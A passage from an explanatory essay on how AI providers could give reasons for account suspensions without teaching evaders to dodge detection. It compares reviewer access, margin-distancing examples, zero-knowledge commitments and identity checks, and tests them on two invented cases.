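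American judges reached a comparable result over the No Fly List. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen Americans had been unable to board planes, and the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. A federal judge in Oregon held that the procedure violated due process, and suggested unclassified summaries or disclosure to lawyers with security clearance. Under a new procedure introduced in 2015, Americans who can't board a flight can find out whether they are on the list. They can then ask which criterion they met, receive an unclassified summary where the government considers one possible, and reply before the final decision. A federal appeals court upheld this procedure in 2019, although an official makes the final decision and some people get very little detail.

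An AI provider could combine the two approaches by sending the user a summary, such as "we linked your account to a fraud network through its payment details", and giving an independent reviewer everything, including which card it was. Mr Y, whose bank's reasons the British ombudsman read in confidence, received no such summary. Unlike a special advocate, the provider's reviewer should be free to question the user, and could hide a revealing question such as "Who else pays with your cards?" among others. The fraud network could still learn something from the questions, but it would have to send someone to answer them.

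Cost limits this scheme. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in half a year, that would take 99,500 hours, or about 110 full-time reviewers. A provider could save most of that by sending out only the appeals in which it withheld a decisive fact. The reviewers would also need protection from the company that paid them, such as fixed terms and the right to publish how often they disagreed with it.

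### Examples that stay away from the borderline

Some researchers have tried to design explanations that show roughly how a system works without showing where its limits are. In *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, Yan and Zhang (2022) considered a bank that explains its lending decisions by publishing anonymous examples of people it approved or refused. They noticed that only applicants near the borderline can change the result with a small lie, so the bank needs to be vague only there. It computes each example's distance from the borderline, called its margin, and leaves out the examples with small margins.

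Suppose the bank approves applicants who score 60 or more, keeps this number secret, and knows that applicants can exaggerate their score by up to 5 points. It publishes one refusal at 58 and one approval at 62. An applicant with 59 then knows the threshold lies between 58 and 62. If every value in that range is equally likely, reporting 59 gives a 25% chance of approval and claiming 64 makes approval certain, so lying raises the chance by 75 percentage points.

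If the bank publishes a refusal at 40 and an approval at 80 instead, the same lie raises the chance from 47.5% to 60%, a gain of only 12.5 points. An applicant who would risk lying for a gain of 20 points now stays honest. In general, for an applicant with score *x* who claims *x′*, the gain is

(min(*x′*, *a*) − *x*) / (*a* − *r*)

where *a* is the lowest published approval and *r* the highest published refusal. The bank looks for the smallest gap between *r* and *a* that keeps the largest possible gain below what would tempt people to lie.

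Yan and Zhang tested the method on real data on credit card defaults. They removed up to 75% of the examples, starting with those closest to the borderline, and measured how confident a simulated applicant could be that a lie would work. Confidence generally fell quickly and then levelled out, so leaving out a small share of the examples achieved most of the benefit. The fall wasn't always steady, and a shortcut for finding the smallest sufficient cut sometimes missed it by up to 55 percentage points. With neural networks trained on another set of credit data, average confidence also fell, but applicants who knew exactly how the bank had trained its network could remain very confident about some borderline cases. Yan and Zhang also proved that in certain settings, removing examples makes lying easier.

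AI providers could use the idea on their help pages by listing clearly allowed and clearly forbidden requests. That would reassure a developer who reviews their own code for flaws, and it would teach a fraud ring almost nothing. It would help the security tester much less, because the method leaves out borderline examples like their request for a password-guessing script. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that people near the borderline may lose the most, and they found that the omissions affect groups unequally.

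Their method also rules out explanations of what would have changed the result, because these show where the borderline is. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### Proving that the rule was the same for everyone

*Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets people check that a computer followed a fixed rule, even when the rule itself has to stay secret. The same method could be applied to account bans.

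1. Before making any decisions, the provider publishes a commitment, a short code computed from its rule and a random number. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, but the provider can't later substitute a different rule without the code failing to match.
2. With each ban, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the committed rule, applied to this user's data, really does lead to a ban, and it reveals nothing else about the rule.

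The method can, for example, provide assurance that all decisions followed the same policy, according to *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a summary of a talk about it. The method can also cover random choices, so a provider that picked accounts at random for extra checks could prove that it hadn't singled anybody out.

An evader learns almost nothing from such a proof, but an innocent user doesn't learn much either. If the provider had used this scheme on log4j's account, the proof would presumably have been valid, because the classifier would have rated identical requests from anyone the same way. The scheme protects people against a provider that bends its rules to get rid of a critic, but it can't show them that the rule itself is wrong about televisions.

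It is also hard to apply to large models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that lets outsiders check properties of a model while its owner keeps the data and the trained values secret. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) places zero-knowledge proofs of a model's individual answers among technologies that need more research and are perhaps five to ten years away, because they take too much computation for the most advanced models.

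One part of the idea would be easy to adopt today: each notice could contain a commitment to the provider's full internal reason. If the case later reached an independent reviewer, the reviewer could check that the provider hadn't invented a better reason after the user appealed. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a proposal for auditing secret government rules, includes similar protection against back-dated records. If the provider had only 16 standard reasons and left the random number out of the commitment, a fraud ring could compute the code for all 16 and see which one matched its notice.

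### Signals that are safe to disclose

A provider has less to hide if it relies on signals that are hard to fake. Koskinas gives the example of South Korea, where players need a national identity number. Riot can ban the person behind the account, and a cheater who wants to return has to buy a new identity. The requirement is public, and Koskinas still calls it remarkably effective.

Riot also tells some suspicious players which Windows security features they must switch on to keep playing. It can disclose this list because a cheater who switches the features on will find it harder to cheat. Similarly, when OpenAI disables an account over a missing identity or age check, it tells the user to complete the check. That instruction is as useful to an honest user as a full explanation would be.

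The burden has to fall more heavily on evaders than on everyone else. A person with one account verifies once, while the average operator in the earlier example held 190 accounts and would spend $95,000 to replace them at $500 per new identity. But honest people also have to spend money or give up privacy. GosuGamers reported in 2026 that only about 35% of Riot's players met its new hardware-security requirements for running Vanguard only during games. Koskinas says in PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off when you're not playing* that Riot will keep such checks optional except in the most competitive play, at the highest ranks or on the strangest devices.

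Anthropic can already require suspected resellers of Claude to verify their identity. If a provider did the same for accounts that share a card, the family could clear itself by proving who it is, without learning about the card. This would not help users who have no accepted identity document, or dissidents who have good reason not to give their names. Evaders could also use stolen identities, and Chavez notes that cheaters often find it easier to steal an existing account than to build a new one.

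### Two suspended accounts under three schemes

Two invented cases show how the choice of scheme changes what people learn. In the first, a researcher asks a model for help getting past the signature check that stops their own television from running unapproved software, and a cybersecurity classifier flags the request. In the second, a fraud ring uses 40 accounts to translate adverts for a fake investment fund. The adverts look ordinary, and the provider finds the accounts only because they share a payment card with an account it had already banned.

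| Scheme | Notice to the researcher | Notice to each of the ring's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| By level | "You broke our rule against cyber abuse. On 21 October you asked for code to get past a television's signature check." | "You broke our rule against fraud. On 21 October you asked for a translation of an advert for a fund we believe is fake." |
| By audience | The same text, plus: "Our classifier flagged the words about the signature check." | "You broke our rule against fraud. Verify your identity to see what led to this decision." |
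| By reviewer | "You broke our rule against cyber abuse by seeking help to defeat a device's security. An independent reviewer has our full file and will read your reply." | "You broke our rule against fraud together with other accounts. An independent reviewer has our full file and will read your reply." |

Under the scheme by level, the researcher can reply with a receipt and a photograph of the television. The ring learns that the provider knows the fund is fake, and will probably reword the adverts. If it keeps the card, the provider can catch it again.

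The audience-based scheme assumes the researcher has already verified their identity. The researcher learns slightly more than before and could use other tools for that step next time. The ring learns less, unless it buys a false identity. One $500 identity would let it read whatever the provider tells verified users, so the provider still shouldn't disclose the card to those users.

The reviewer's notice is vaguer for the researcher, who will recognise the television if it was their only project but may struggle if they were working on ten devices. Yet the ring learns more from it than from the notice by level, because it reveals that the provider has linked the accounts. The ring may then replace its cards, devices and email addresses all at once. But if the provider mistook the family for part of the ring, the words "together with other accounts" would be the family's only clue to what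 went wrong. The notice by level would have quoted some harmless request and left them baffled.

### Vague and false reasons

In the scheme by level, everything the ring reads is true, but it may still wrongly believe that the adverts exposed it. Omitting the signal nearly always misleads somebody in this way, and a provider that refused to allow that would have to disclose everything or nothing. A notice that blamed the adverts when the provider had no objection to them would be harder to defend.

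A deliberately false reason might mislead the ring, but it would also mislead the people the provider had banned by mistake. If the provider blamed the ring's email addresses, the ring might waste money replacing them and keep using the same card. People banned by mistake would waste their appeals answering an accusation that had nothing to do with their ban. The ring would discover the lie after testing a few accounts, and from then on nobody would have reason to believe the provider's notices. Where Article 17 applies, a false reason would also break the law, since the provider has to state the facts it relied on. Cohen and colleagues' bank gets its advantage without lying, because the real rule must always be among those it names.

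A provider could also lie about its certainty, for example by blaming an inconclusive automated check when it didn't want the customer. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proposes a way to catch a related trick, in which a company trains a model to appear unsure about certain people. The company has to prove, without revealing the model, that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right on a set of test cases.

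Vague reasons are easier to justify when they are true, when the secrecy protects something specific, and when somebody independent can see the full reasons. Even then, they can make a decision seem arbitrary. Fenwick, a law firm that writes about disputes over game bans, warns of this risk when players can't see how a decision was made, though it accepts that studios often need to hide their detection methods.

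A provider can reduce that harm by admitting that it has left something out. If the notice says "We are withholding part of the reason to protect our detection systems," an innocent user knows to go to the reviewer instead of guessing which habit to change.
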